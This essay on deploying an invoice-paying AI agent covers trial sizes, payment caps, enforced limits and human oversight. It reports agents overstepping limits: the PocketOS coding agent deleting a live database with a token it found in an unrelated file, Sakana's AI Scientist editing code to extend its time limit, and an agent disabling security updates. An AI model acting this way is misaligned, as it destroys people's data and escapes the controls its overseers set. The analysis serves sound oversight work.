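Benchmarks are probably most useful to a deployer as a source of things to test. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on tasks that included matching invoices to purchase orders. In some runs, the system's reply left it unclear whether an operation had gone through. The agents completed 67 of 180 attempts when the operation had gone through, about as many as with clear replies (70 of 180), but only 14 when it had not. In 235 of the 310 runs where an unclear reply appeared, the agent neither managed to check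 what had happened nor retried successfully. An invoice agent is in the same position whenever the payment interface times out, and a company can easily simulate a few time-outs in a trial.

### How large a trial has to be

A trial on the company's own invoices is better evidence, because it uses the suppliers, layouts and purchase orders that the agent will actually meet. Suppose the invented company wants to be 95% confident that the agent gets fewer than 0.5% of payments wrong. If the true error rate were exactly 0.5%, the chance of *n* invoices in a row without an error would be 0.995ⁿ. The company needs *n* to be large enough that an agent that bad would get through by luck no more than 5% of the time:

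0.995ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.995 ≈ 598

Because ln 0.05 is very close to −3, the number of error-free invoices needed is roughly three divided by the error rate, a shortcut called the rule of three. Here, 3 ÷ 0.005 = 600 invoices. Drug-safety specialists use the same rule to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial suffered, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives the exact formula for software that reads invoices and bank statements. To show an error rate below one in a thousand, a company would need about 2,995 cases with no errors.

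A trial can appear error-free because nobody looked carefully enough to find the errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, therefore recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked before concluding anything from a count of zero. If a clerk finds no errors in 600 payments, that is much stronger evidence that the payments were correct if the clerk reconciled them against orders and bank records than if the clerk skimmed them.

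Requiring 600 clean invoices is also a harsh test. The invented agent, whose true error rate is 0.5%, would make three errors on average and pass only about one time in twenty. Even an agent that erred once in a thousand invoices would fail nearly half the time. If one error turns up, the company needs about 950 invoices to support the same claim, and with two errors about 1,260. It must plan for these larger samples in advance, because a company that keeps extending the trial until the numbers look good can no longer claim 95% confidence in them. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests automated control policies in simulation, shows that the number of runs needed also grows with failures at a looser standard. Certifying a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one and 132 with three.

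A larger trial that tolerates some errors is often more sensible. If the agent gets 10 of 2,000 invoices wrong, the company can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 0.85%.

The arithmetic assumes that the invoices are independent, but Lonkar warns that invoices from one supplier share a template, so an agent that reads one correctly will probably read them all correctly. Six hundred invoices from 10 suppliers therefore provide much weaker evidence than 600 from 300 suppliers. He also proves that a system can have a better average score than another but do worse on the one field that matters, and he recommends separate limits for critical items such as amounts, identifiers and currency. Those limits require a larger sample. To be 95% confident that five separate error rates are all below 0.5%, the company can require 99% confidence in each, which takes about 919 clean invoices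 instead of 598.

Even a well-run trial provides almost no evidence about rare, large losses. Suppose that one invoice in 10,000 leads the invented agent to send $300,000 to a fraudster. A trial of 600 invoices would miss this fault 94% of the time. At 2,000 invoices a month, the fault would occur about once every five months and cost an average of $60,000 a month, five times the agent's ordinary losses. No affordable trial will measure such a risk. The company has to test for it by giving the agent forged invoices and fake requests to change bank details, and has to cap the possible loss from any one payment.

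Trial results, like a performance history, go out of date when the provider replaces the model or the company changes the agent's instructions or tools. Arora and colleagues propose rerunning the tests at every model upgrade, including tests of whether the agent still stays within its permissions and hands over difficult cases when it should.

### A record in use

An agent that has paid invoices for a year has a longer record than any trial could supply. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish an agent's reputation, which is its public history, from trust, which is the level of assurance a particular delegator requires for a particular job. An agent with an excellent reputation can still provide too little assurance for a high-stakes task. An agent can also build a reputation by accepting only easy work, so a vendor's claim of ten million correct payments means little until the buyer knows what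 kind of payments they were.

The company's own record can mislead too. If the company learns of errors only from complaints, it will hear from suppliers who were underpaid but seldom from those who were paid twice. The record is good evidence only if someone regularly checks a random sample of payments that nobody has complained about. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that mix people and AI, recommends keeping a register of every delegated task, with the reason for delegating it and its performance so far. The framework also recommends making it routine to hand work back to people, since organisations under pressure to be productive tend to delegate more and more.

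### The people who would otherwise do it

An error rate of 0.5% is best judged against the company's real alternative, its existing accounts department. APQC's *Percentage of total annual number of disbursements processed which are duplicate or erroneous*, drawn from 1,686 companies, has a median of 1.5%. According to Wiggins, top performers report 0.8% and bottom performers 2%. If each wrong payment cost $1,200 whoever made it, the invented company would compare as follows.

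| Who pays the 2,000 invoices | Error rate | Wrong payments a month | Expected monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented agent | 0.5% | 10 | $12,000 |
| Top performers | 0.8% | 16 | $19,200 |
| Median company | 1.5% | 30 | $36,000 |
| Bottom performers | 2.0% | 40 | $48,000 |

The comparison is rough because APQC's error rates are for whole payment processes, many of them partly automated, rather than for unaided clerks. The company would do better to measure its own error rates.

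Labour costs matter as well. APQC's *Total cost to perform the process "process accounts payable (AP)" per invoice* gives a median of $6.00, or $12,000 a month for 2,000 invoices. A median company therefore spends or loses about $48,000 a month on the job. With the agent, it would lose $12,000 to errors and pay to run and supervise the agent, so it could save up to $36,000 a month. The rare $300,000 fraud would cancel that saving, unless the clerks would fall for it equally often.

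A company may also find it harder to return a task to people once an agent has taken it over. It may have dismissed the clerks who used to process its invoices, for example. Tomašev and colleagues expect people who stop doing routine work to lose the skill to handle the difficult cases that remain, and suggest giving people some tasks that an agent could do.

### When refusing an agent could be careless

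If an agent does a job more safely than people do, deciding not to use it means omitting a precaution. On 7 July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published its final legal statement on liability for AI harms, which concluded that existing English law can generally deal with them (Freshfields, 2026). Legal Cheek's *Taskforce warning* (2026) reports that, according to the statement, lawyers can be liable for failing to use AI as well as for using it incorrectly. The test is what a reasonable professional of comparable rank or specialism should have done.

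The taskforce is an industry-led body whose statements do not bind courts, although it points out that English judges have adopted its earlier ones (Legal Futures, *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*). Claimants must still prove causation, as Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) notes for medical claims.

The invented company is mostly risking its own money, so its refusal to use an agent would seldom wrong anyone else. If it paid suppliers on behalf of clients, with the median error rate, a client could argue that the agent would have cut expected losses by $24,000 a month, and that under Learned Hand's formula the company should have used it if it cost less than that. The client would need sound evidence that the agent really was better, including on rare large losses, which few companies have at present. Whether the refusal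 caused a loss would depend on the error. An agent would probably have avoided a tired clerk's typing slip, but it might have accepted the same misleading paperwork. It is therefore hard to call refusal careless until good trial results are available and comparable firms are acting on them. A company that declines after a proper trial is in a stronger position than one that never investigated.

### Writing the conditions down

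Reliance conditions are what must be true before it is reasonable to act on an agent's work without redoing it. Arora and colleagues want teams to commit in advance to a measurable advantage over the current process. A team that sets the threshold after seeing the results can justify almost any result. In Arora and colleagues' hospital example, the agent must reduce discharge delays and medication errors by at least 20% over 90 patient episodes.

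The invented company's statement might look like this.

| Part | Invented reliance conditions for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Permitted cases | The supplier has been on file for 90 days, the bank details match the file, and the invoice matches an open purchase order and a delivery record. The amount is within the agent's payment limit. |
| Cases for staff | New suppliers, changed bank details, credit notes, and services that nobody can check against a delivery record. |
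| Required evidence | For one month the agent proposes payments while clerks make them. Of 2,000 permitted invoices from a wide range of suppliers, the agent gets at most 12 wrong, sends none to the wrong account, and has a lower error rate than the clerks. It also passes separate tests with forged invoices, duplicates and payment time-outs. |
| Events that end reliance | A new model version, or a change to the agent's instructions or tools. Any payment to an account not on file. Nineteen or more wrong payments in a month. Too few trained clerks to take the work back. |
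| What happens then | Clerks pay the invoices until the agent passes the trial again. |

The company can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1% if it finds no more than twelve errors in 2,000. An agent with a true rate of 0.5% would meet that limit about four times in five. If the agent sends no payments to the wrong account, the company can use the rule of three to say with the same confidence that the rate of that error is below 0.15%. The figure of nineteen errors allows for bad luck, because an agent with a true rate of 0.5% would reach it in fewer than one month in a hundred.

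One could object that such conditions only look precise. Aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours, but nobody has set a comparable figure for invoice agents. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, argue that a duty of care assumes a professional baseline, and that AI agents have none. Two sensible finance directors could enter limits of 1% and 3% in the same table, and neither could prove the other wrong. A director in a hurry could choose whatever figure the agent already meets.

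The best reply is that a company can base the figures on the work the agent replaces. A company whose clerks get 1.5% of payments wrong can defend a limit of 1% but would struggle to defend 3%. Once the limit is written down, an outsider can also tell whether the company kept to it, because thirteen errors is a failure. For this reason, Lonkar insists that an organisation set its limits before it sees the test results and not relax them afterwards. English trustees already do something similar. They must write a policy for their investment manager, although no statute tells them what return to seek.

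That reply doesn't help with the parts of an agent that the company doesn't control. A condition that the company stop relying on the agent when the model changes is useless if the provider changes the model without telling anyone. The company needs the provider to promise notice of changes, and it could also run the same fifty test invoices through the agent every week and check whether any answers have changed.

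## Setting the limits of the agent's authority

A company can set sensible conditions for relying on an agent and still leave the agent able to ignore them. The hypothetical invoice agent, for example, may pay only into bank accounts on the supplier file. The company could write that rule into the agent's instructions, which the model reads along with the invoice and usually follows. It could also have its bank refuse any transfer to an account that isn't on the list. The bank's refusal is an enforced limit because, unlike the instruction, it works even if the model misreads the invoice or falls for a fraud.

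### How PocketOS lost its database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a test version of the software where mistakes should not reach customers. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the agent tried to fix a credential problem by deleting some storage at the company's cloud provider, Railway. The agent sent the deletion command using an API token, a short code that lets one program give commands to another, which it had found in an unrelated file. The storage held the live database. Railway's system did not require confirmation, and the database and its backups were deleted in nine seconds. Some rental firms could not find records for the people arriving to pick up their cars.

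Different choices could have stopped the sequence at any of five points.

| What happened | Choice that would have prevented it | Who could have made it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent met a credential problem and set out to delete storage | Software that blocks deletion commands until a person agrees | PocketOS or Cursor's maker |
| It found a token in an unrelated file | Keeping live credentials out of every file the agent can read | PocketOS |
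| The token, created for managing web domains, could also delete storage | A token that works only for managing domains | Railway, by offering one |
| Railway carried out the deletion at once | A delay during which the customer can undo it | Railway |
| The backups disappeared with the database | A separate copy, under credentials the agent cannot reach | PocketOS |

The agent did have safety instructions. According to ACS, the Australian Computer Society, PocketOS's founder Jer Crane said that the rules in Cursor and those in his own project settings had "failed simultaneously". Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* reproduces one rule that the agent cited afterwards, which prohibited destructive git commands, which alter a project's stored code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a database is not a git command, so a model could have followed that rule and still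 deleted the database. Crane concluded that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing". Software that refuses every action not on an approved list can block harmful actions that the writer of an instruction didn't foresee.

Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane complained that no token could be restricted to particular operations. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that Railway already offered tokens that worked for only one project or environment, but that PocketOS's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process did not make the right choice obvious. Both sides may be right, because the narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes are limited mainly in where they work, not in which commands they can send. If PocketOS needed the token to manage domains for its live service, an agent with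 a narrower one might still have deleted the live database. Keeping the token away from the agent would have been a more reliable precaution.

Railway's dashboard gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but deletions through its API took effect immediately. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about storage that another customer had lost on 13 April, a Railway employee noted that the API documentation called such deletions permanent. Crane believed that his latest recoverable backup was three months old, but Railway also kept off-site disaster backups and had recovered the data by 27 April. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway then extended the 48-hour delay to the API. PocketOS was lucky. A company that exercises reasonable care would know beforehand which backups it has and whether they would survive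 a deletion.

When critics said Crane had given the agent too much access, he replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it". This is a weak defence, because an agent that can read a computer's files can use any credential in them. He has a better excuse for not knowing how powerful the token was, because he had created it for a minor task and says Railway gave no warning.

Similar losses have continued. In September, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly wiped a finished season. These reports make it hard for a deployer to call the danger unforeseeable, though they do not show how often agents cause such losses.

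### Identity, access and expiry

On 1 May, a week after the PocketOS deletion, the US cyber security agency CISA (2026) announced joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and counterparts in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), warns that agents "may even bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives" and recommends constraints that an agent cannot override.

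One of their scenarios closely resembles the invoice example. An organisation lets an agent manage procurement and, to reduce friction, gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. The organisation reviews those permissions only when it deploys the agent. An attacker later breaks into a minor tool the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments with the agent's privileges. The logs look legitimate because every action appears under a trusted identity.

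The agencies would give each agent its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys, and deny access to any agent not listed in a central register. If the invented company instead let its agent log in as an accounts clerk, the agent would have all of the clerk's access. The bank's records would not show which of them had made a payment, and the company could not lock out the agent without locking out the clerk.

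Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the access its task requires. The invoice agent needs to read purchase orders, delivery records and the supplier file, and to submit payments, but it does not need to edit the supplier file. If it could, a forged email announcing new bank details might lead it to change the file and pay the fraudster, and the bank's check against the file would not detect the fraud.

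Test and live systems need separate credentials as well as separate names. PocketOS's agent was working in staging, but the token it found also worked on the live system. The invented company should test its agent with keys to a dummy bank account and keep the real keys elsewhere. Backups need similar separation, because a nightly copy of the company's ledger offers little protection if the agent's credentials can delete it. The agencies also advise keeping agents from writing to their own logs, so that a faulty or compromised agent cannot erase the evidence.

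Permissions should expire, too. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend credentials that expire when a job is complete, and software that checks permissions on every request. If the software checks only at start-up, an agent can keep using a permission after the company withdraws it. The invoice agent's key might work only during office hours and expire at the end of each month unless a manager renews it, so a forgotten agent would lose its access. PocketOS's long-lived token kept working until it was misused.

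The agencies go further and say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A strict reading would probably rule out paying invoices. But the risk of a task depends partly on the limits on the agent. An agent that can send only modest sums to known suppliers is much less dangerous than one that can empty the account.

### Capping the worst day

Suppose the invented company's bank limits the agent to $10,000 per payment and $50,000 per day. Whatever the agent does, it can then misdirect at most $50,000 a day. These caps work even if the company doesn't know why the agent might fail or how likely that is, so they are especially useful against faults too rare to measure in any affordable trial.

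One such fault was the $300,000 fraud, which would happen 0.2 times a month on average and cost $60,000 a month without caps. The caps would reduce that expected loss:

With one payment at the limit: 0.2 × $10,000 = $2,000 a month

With a full day's payments at the limit: 0.2 × $50,000 = $10,000 a month

Even in the last case, the caps reduce the expected loss by $50,000 a month. Under Learned Hand's formula, they are worth having unless they cost more than that. The main cost is probably the time clerks spend paying the larger invoices.

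A cap on each payment would not be enough, because a fraudster could ask for thirty payments of $10,000. The $50,000 daily cap would spread those payments over at least six days and give someone time to notice. But if nobody looks at the account for a week, the agent can still lose several times the daily cap, so the size of the cap and the frequency of checks have to be chosen together.

The caps barely reduce losses from ordinary errors, because most of the agent's usual wrong payments would fall well below both limits. The expected loss from these errors would remain about $12,000 a month. Caps on payments also don't limit other kinds of harm, such as the agent sending suppliers' bank details to a stranger.

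A daily cap also has to be high enough for the agent to pay the company's usual invoices. A cap of $50,000 a day allows $1.05 million over 21 working days, or an average of $525 for each of 2,000 invoices. The company's average invoice may well be larger than that, since a wrong payment loses $1,200 on average. In that case, clerks would have to pay some of the invoices, or the company would have to raise the cap and accept a larger possible loss in a single day.

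A daily cap can allow larger losses than intended if its details are wrong. If the total resets at midnight, a faulty agent could pay out $50,000 just before and another $50,000 just after, so the bank should count over any 24 hours. Some agents can create others to help them, so the cap should also cover the payments those agents make. A limit on the number of payments would help against many small duplicates. The company normally pays about 95 invoices a day, so it could have the bank stop the agent at 150 payments.

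The agent must not be able to change the caps. A cap is little better than an instruction if the agent can edit the settings file that contains it. Knight Capital's $2 million limit was no better, because no software enforced it.

### Rules that software can check

A bank can enforce a cap on an amount, but many company rules depend on circumstances. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to write such rules so that a computer can apply them. "Deontic" means concerned with duty and permission. The policy engines companies commonly use decide only whether to allow an action. The paper's system, AgenticRei, can also record what the agent must do afterwards, when it is excused from doing so, and which rule prevails in a conflict. The invoice agent's rules might include the following.

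| Type of rule | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Permission | The agent may pay an invoice that matches an open purchase order. |
| Prohibition | The agent may not pay a supplier with which the company is in dispute. |
| Obligation | After paying more than $5,000, the agent must notify the finance manager within an hour. |
| Dispensation | The agent need not send that notice for the monthly rent. |
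| Priority | The finance director's signed release overrides the prohibition on paying a supplier in dispute. |

When the agent tries to act, AgenticRei intercepts the attempt and reduces it to a subject, an action and a resource, such as "invoice agent, pay, invoice 4471". A separate program checks these against the rules and either permits or blocks the action. The action is also blocked if no rule covers it, or if the program crashes or takes too long. The language model has no part in the decision, which takes less than 10 milliseconds. A forged invoice might therefore lead the model to attempt a prohibited payment, but the payment would still be blocked.

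Joshi and colleagues contrast this with A2AS, a security framework that relies mainly on putting policies into the model's context. Its developers acknowledge that a model may misinterpret those policies or follow them only partially.

In one worked example, a payments agent may carry out a high-value transaction only if it presents an approval credential from a treasury authority named in the policy. An approved payment can also create a duty to file a report with American regulators within 15 days, but the policy waives this duty for exempt counterparties. The system records which rule decided each request and which version of the policy was in force.

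That record helps with what Joshi and colleagues call authority creep. A company starts with a cautious pilot, then gradually relaxes confirmation steps and raises thresholds until the agent has far more power than anyone would have approved at the outset. They quote a description of the result: "no one made a bad decision; no one made the decision at all". If the invoice agent's $10,000 limit is part of a policy that only the finance director can change, the director has to decide whether to raise it to $25,000 during a busy December, and that decision is recorded with a name and date.

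AgenticRei is still a prototype, and it only simulates credential checks. It enforces prohibitions better than duties. The software can withhold a payment, but it cannot make the agent send the notice that should follow. It can only track the deadline and alert someone if the notice doesn't arrive. Writing the rules takes knowledge of both governance and formal logic, which few teams have. A wrong payment will still go through if it breaks no rule, for example when a delivery record is mistaken.

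### Setting goals and writing rules

An agent still has choices to make within its enforced limits, and the way someone describes the task affects them. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied how people instruct machines when cheating would earn them more money. Participants watched a die roll in private and reported the result, earning one US cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2 and so on. Over ten rolls, an honest person would earn 35 cents on average, while someone who always reported a 6 would earn 60.

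In the first experiment, 597 people either reported their own die rolls or delegated the reports to a machine. One group of delegators had to write explicit rules for what number the machine should report for each face of the die. Others chose its training data or gave it a high-level goal. Honesty was about 95% when people reported for themselves. It fell when they delegated, and much further when they set a goal than when they wrote rules.

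A likely reason is that people who cheat by writing a rule can see the lie, because they have to write something like "if the die shows 1, report 6". People who set a goal can ask for more profit and leave the rest to the machine. The preprint *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour* reports the same pattern whether people chose to delegate or had to.

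Köbis and colleagues found that machines were far more likely than human agents to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Adding task-specific prohibitions reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it. This is another reason not to treat a prohibition in the agent's instructions as an enforced limit.

Suppose the invented company's finance director tells the invoice agent to "hold on to cash for as long as possible". The agent might delay payments already due or query plainly correct invoices, though the director asked for neither. An instruction to pay every matched invoice on its due date would make this less likely. Vague goals are also risky when the delegator does not want to cheat. The cyber agencies give the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid reboots.

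Nobody knows whether the effect would be as large in a company. The experiments involved a few cents, and a finance director has to worry about auditors and keeping their job, though the die task does predict some behaviour outside the laboratory, such as fare-dodging. Explicit rules also have a drawback, because the company wanted an agent partly to handle invoices that fixed rules can't. A sensible compromise is to write explicit rules for decisions where the company could gain at someone else's expense, such as when to pay or dispute a bill, and to set goals for harmless ones, such as how to read an unfamiliar invoice layout.

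### Authority the delegator does not have

Nobody can give an agent authority they lack. If an accounts clerk may approve payments only up to $2,000, the clerk should not be able to authorise an $8,000 payment by telling an agent to make it. Software can easily miss this if it checks what the agent is allowed to do but not who is asking. Security specialists call this the "confused deputy" problem. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an employee outside the privileged IT group asks an agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it. To prevent this, the system has to check the permissions of the person making the request as well as the agent's.

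The limits of an agent's authority are harder to determine when a user has permission to do something but a third party objects to an agent doing it for them. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an AI tool that shops on Amazon for its users, and won a preliminary injunction that blocked the tool. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the injunction on 4 August 2026. Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports that the court thought Amazon unlikely to prove that the tool had "accessed" its servers in violation of computer hacking laws. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that, on the court's reasoning, it is the user who accesses the site, through the agent.

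Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The ruling settled only whether the ban should apply while the lawsuit proceeds. The lawsuit was still continuing in August (Begeek's *Perplexity force Amazon à accepter une nouvelle réalité du web*, 2026).

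The ruling makes it easier for people to delegate what they may already do themselves, but it doesn't give them new authority. A customer whom Amazon had banned could not regain access by sending an agent. The ruling concerned hacking laws, so it does not settle whether a website's terms of use can forbid agents. If the invented company wants its agent to log in to suppliers' websites and download invoices, it should read the sites' terms first. If the user counts as the one accessing a site through an agent, a deployer may find it harder to argue that what the agent did there was somebody else's act.

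## Choosing where and how people check the work

Enforced limits do little to prevent mistakes in actions the agent is allowed to take, such as paying $400 to the wrong supplier on the approved list. Most of the invented company's expected loss of $12,000 a month comes from such mistakes, so people have to find them. The company has to choose an oversight structure, meaning who checks the agent's work, at which points, and what they can do about an error.

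A person can shape the task before the agent starts, approve an action before the agent takes it, watch the agent and interrupt it, or audit the work afterwards. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, Data & Society, July 2026) describes how such checks work in a computational biology laboratory, where biologists and computer scientists test how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex carry out ordinary research tasks.

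Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene usefully only if they know where an agent tends to fail, can see what it is doing, and can control it. A pause button does not help someone who cannot tell when to press it. Companies that build agents often provide pause buttons and confirmation prompts without a readable account of the agent's work, because these controls are easier to design.

### What each kind of check can catch

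Shaping the task is the easiest way to avoid a foreseen failure. The laboratory team disagreed about how much to tell an agent in advance. A minimal prompt gave it the goal, the data and the desired output. A maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made functions. The supervisor worried that a maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the test, so that the agent only had to assemble it. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt but cost more to run with the maximal one.

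A company using an agent to pay invoices would be happy to write the solution into its instructions, but writing everything down takes time and still covers only the failures the company has thought of. Passi and Singh cite the AI Scientist, a research agent from the company Sakana AI. When its experiments ran over a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Someone who sets a time limit may not think to forbid extending it.

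Prior approval can stop a harmful action that nobody foresaw, but only if the request shows the approver enough to recognise the harm. If PocketOS's agent had asked permission to delete some storage, the request would have helped only if it made clear that the storage held the live database. An approver who sees one step at a time can also miss an error that arises only when the steps are combined, as when the banking agents deducted the same fees twice. If people have to approve everything, the agent saves them little work. Passi and Singh add that a reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people grow complacent.

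Live monitoring works best when the person watching has a simple sign that something is wrong. In one laboratory task, an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so the lead researcher, Ryo, plotted the positions of two leg tips over a couple of seconds. If one line did not rise as the other fell, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. The plot was much quicker to read than a log, but it could not reveal every fault. For example, an agent that moves data between Python, which counts from zero, and MATLAB, which counts from one, can shift every label by one video frame without stopping the code from running or making the plot look implausible.

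The laboratory team did not watch its agents as they worked, so this example shows what a useful warning sign looks like but not whether people can react to one in time. Often they can't, as when PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds. Knight Capital's staff had time to see its positions growing, but they had no procedure for disconnecting the router. Live monitoring therefore suits harm that builds up over minutes or hours, provided the person watching has the authority to stop the agent. Faster harm needs an automatic stop, such as the invented company's limit of 150 payments a day.

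An audit can examine both the agent's result and how the agent reached it. In another laboratory task, an agent had to compare the average speed of all the flies with a light on and with it off. Its figures fell within the permitted tolerance, but when the team read through its steps, they found that it had used only one fly, which happened to move at close to the average speed. Ryo called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". An invoice agent could make a similar mistake if it paid the correct rent each month by copying the previous payment, and someone checking only the amounts wouldn't notice until the rent changed.

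Audits come too late to prevent the harm, and they can be laborious. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Anyone retracing their steps would have had to read 7,230 words. Auditing an invoice payment is much easier, because a clerk can compare the bank record with the purchase order without reading anything the agent wrote.

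These cases come from one laboratory, so they show that such failures happen but not how often. Looking for agents' mistakes was also the team's job, so an accounts department with other work to do would probably miss more of them.

### Matching the check to the action

The more harm an action could do and the harder it is to undo, the earlier people need to check it. For the hypothetical invoice agent, this might lead to the following choices.

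| Action | Stakes | Can the company undo it? | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning an invoice to a budget category | Low | Yes, at any time | Audit a sample each month |
| Paying a $40 stationery bill | Low | Only if the supplier cooperates | Set limits beforehand, then audit a sample |
| Preparing a $9,000 payment that the bank holds for two days | High | Yes, until the bank releases it | Review it during the two days |
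| Sending $9,000 immediately | High | Perhaps not | Prior approval |
| Paying hundreds of small bills in an hour | Low for each, high in total | Only in part | Live monitoring with an automatic stop |

The two $9,000 payments differ only in the delay. Holding payments lets a clerk check them in a batch, which is quicker than answering a separate request for each one and makes duplicates easier to spot. But if the bank releases payments automatically unless someone objects, they could go out unreviewed while the clerk is on holiday. Requiring a clerk's agreement is safer for the largest payments.

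The name of an action is a poor guide to its stakes. Editing one field in a supplier's record can misdirect payments if the field holds the bank details, even though the edit sounds trivial.

Passi and Singh want organisations to decide in advance who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials or order it to redo the work, and to give those people enough time and training. Otherwise the nearest employee becomes what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent. If a company names an accounts clerk as the agent's supervisor but gives the clerk no way to stop payments, the clerk can be blamed when a payment goes wrong, but the company is no better protected.

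### What reviewing the invoices costs and saves

Suppose the invented company considers having clerks review all 2,000 invoices before payment. Each review takes five minutes and costs $3, at $36 an hour for a clerk. The clerks catch errors that account for 60% of the expected loss.

Cost: 2,000 × $3 = $6,000 a month

Loss averted: 60% × $12,000 = $7,200 a month

Compared with no review, this passes Learned Hand's test. It would also take about 167 hours a month, more than a full-time job for one person.

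The loss is unlikely to be spread evenly, though. Suppose the 100 largest invoices carry 70% of it, or $8,400. For example, in a typical month, one of the ten wrong payments might lose $8,400 on a large invoice while the other nine lose $400 each. The company could then pay a clerk $15 per large invoice to spend 25 minutes ringing the supplier or checking the delivery. Suppose this more careful review catches 80% of the loss on those invoices.

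Cost: 100 × $15 = $1,500 a month

Loss averted: 80% × $8,400 = $6,720 a month

The company now prevents nearly as much loss as before for a quarter of the cost. It still has to decide whether to check the other 1,900 invoices at $3 each, which would again catch 60% of the loss.

Cost: 1,900 × $3 = $5,700 a month

Loss averted: 60% × $3,600 = $2,160 a month

The Hand formula does not require this extra review, because it costs more than twice what it saves.

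| Who reviews what | Cost of review | Loss averted | Loss remaining | Review cost plus remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $0 | $0 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| All 2,000 invoices at $3 | $6,000 | $7,200 | $4,800 | $10,800 |
| The 100 largest at $15 | $1,500 | $6,720 | $5,280 | $6,780 |
| The 100 largest at $15, the rest at $3 | $7,200 | $8,880 | $3,120 | $10,320 |

A claimant could argue that reviewing everything would have caught a $400 error and would have been worth its cost. The company can answer that its cheaper review provided most of the same benefit, and that extending it to the small invoices would have wasted money.

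The conclusion does not depend much on the 70% figure. With these costs and catch rates, reviewing the 100 largest invoices is worthwhile if they account for more than about 16% of the expected loss, while reviewing the others is worthwhile only if they account for more than about 79%. The catch rates are less certain, because a company rarely knows how many errors its reviewers miss. The formula counts only dollars, and losing $400 may matter far more to a self-employed cleaner than to the company that failed to pay them.

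Reviewing only large invoices also risks missing a decline in the agent's accuracy on small ones. If an update made the agent misread a tenth of the small invoices, it would misdirect 190 payments a month and lose 190 × $400 = $76,000. To guard against this, a clerk could check five randomly chosen small invoices a day for about $315 a month. If the clerk notices 60% of the errors in the sample, they would catch the first misread invoice after about 17 checks on average, or on the fourth day. By then the fault would have cost about $14,000. The checks are worth their cost if such a fault is likely to occur more than about once in sixteen years.

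### How good reviewers can hide a weak agent

Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, treats the choice of checks as an optimisation problem, which is to find the least oversight that still delivers the required quality. Reviewers' time is limited, and an hour spent rechecking reliable work is an hour not spent on fragile work. The model behind the calculation separates the agent's raw quality, meaning the share of its work that is right before anyone corrects it, from the quality the organisation finally delivers:

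delivered quality = raw quality + (1 − raw quality) × catch rate × share reviewed

In Azevedo's example, the agent is right 66.7% of the time, and reviewers check all its work and correct 70% of its errors. Delivered quality is then 0.667 + 0.333 × 0.70 = 0.90. Anyone who sees only the finished work will overestimate the agent's accuracy by 35%, an effect Azevedo calls masking. A misled manager might give the agent more authority, or dismiss the reviewers whose corrections made it look good. In Azevedo's simulations, rules that relied on corrected results gave agents 36% too much authority.

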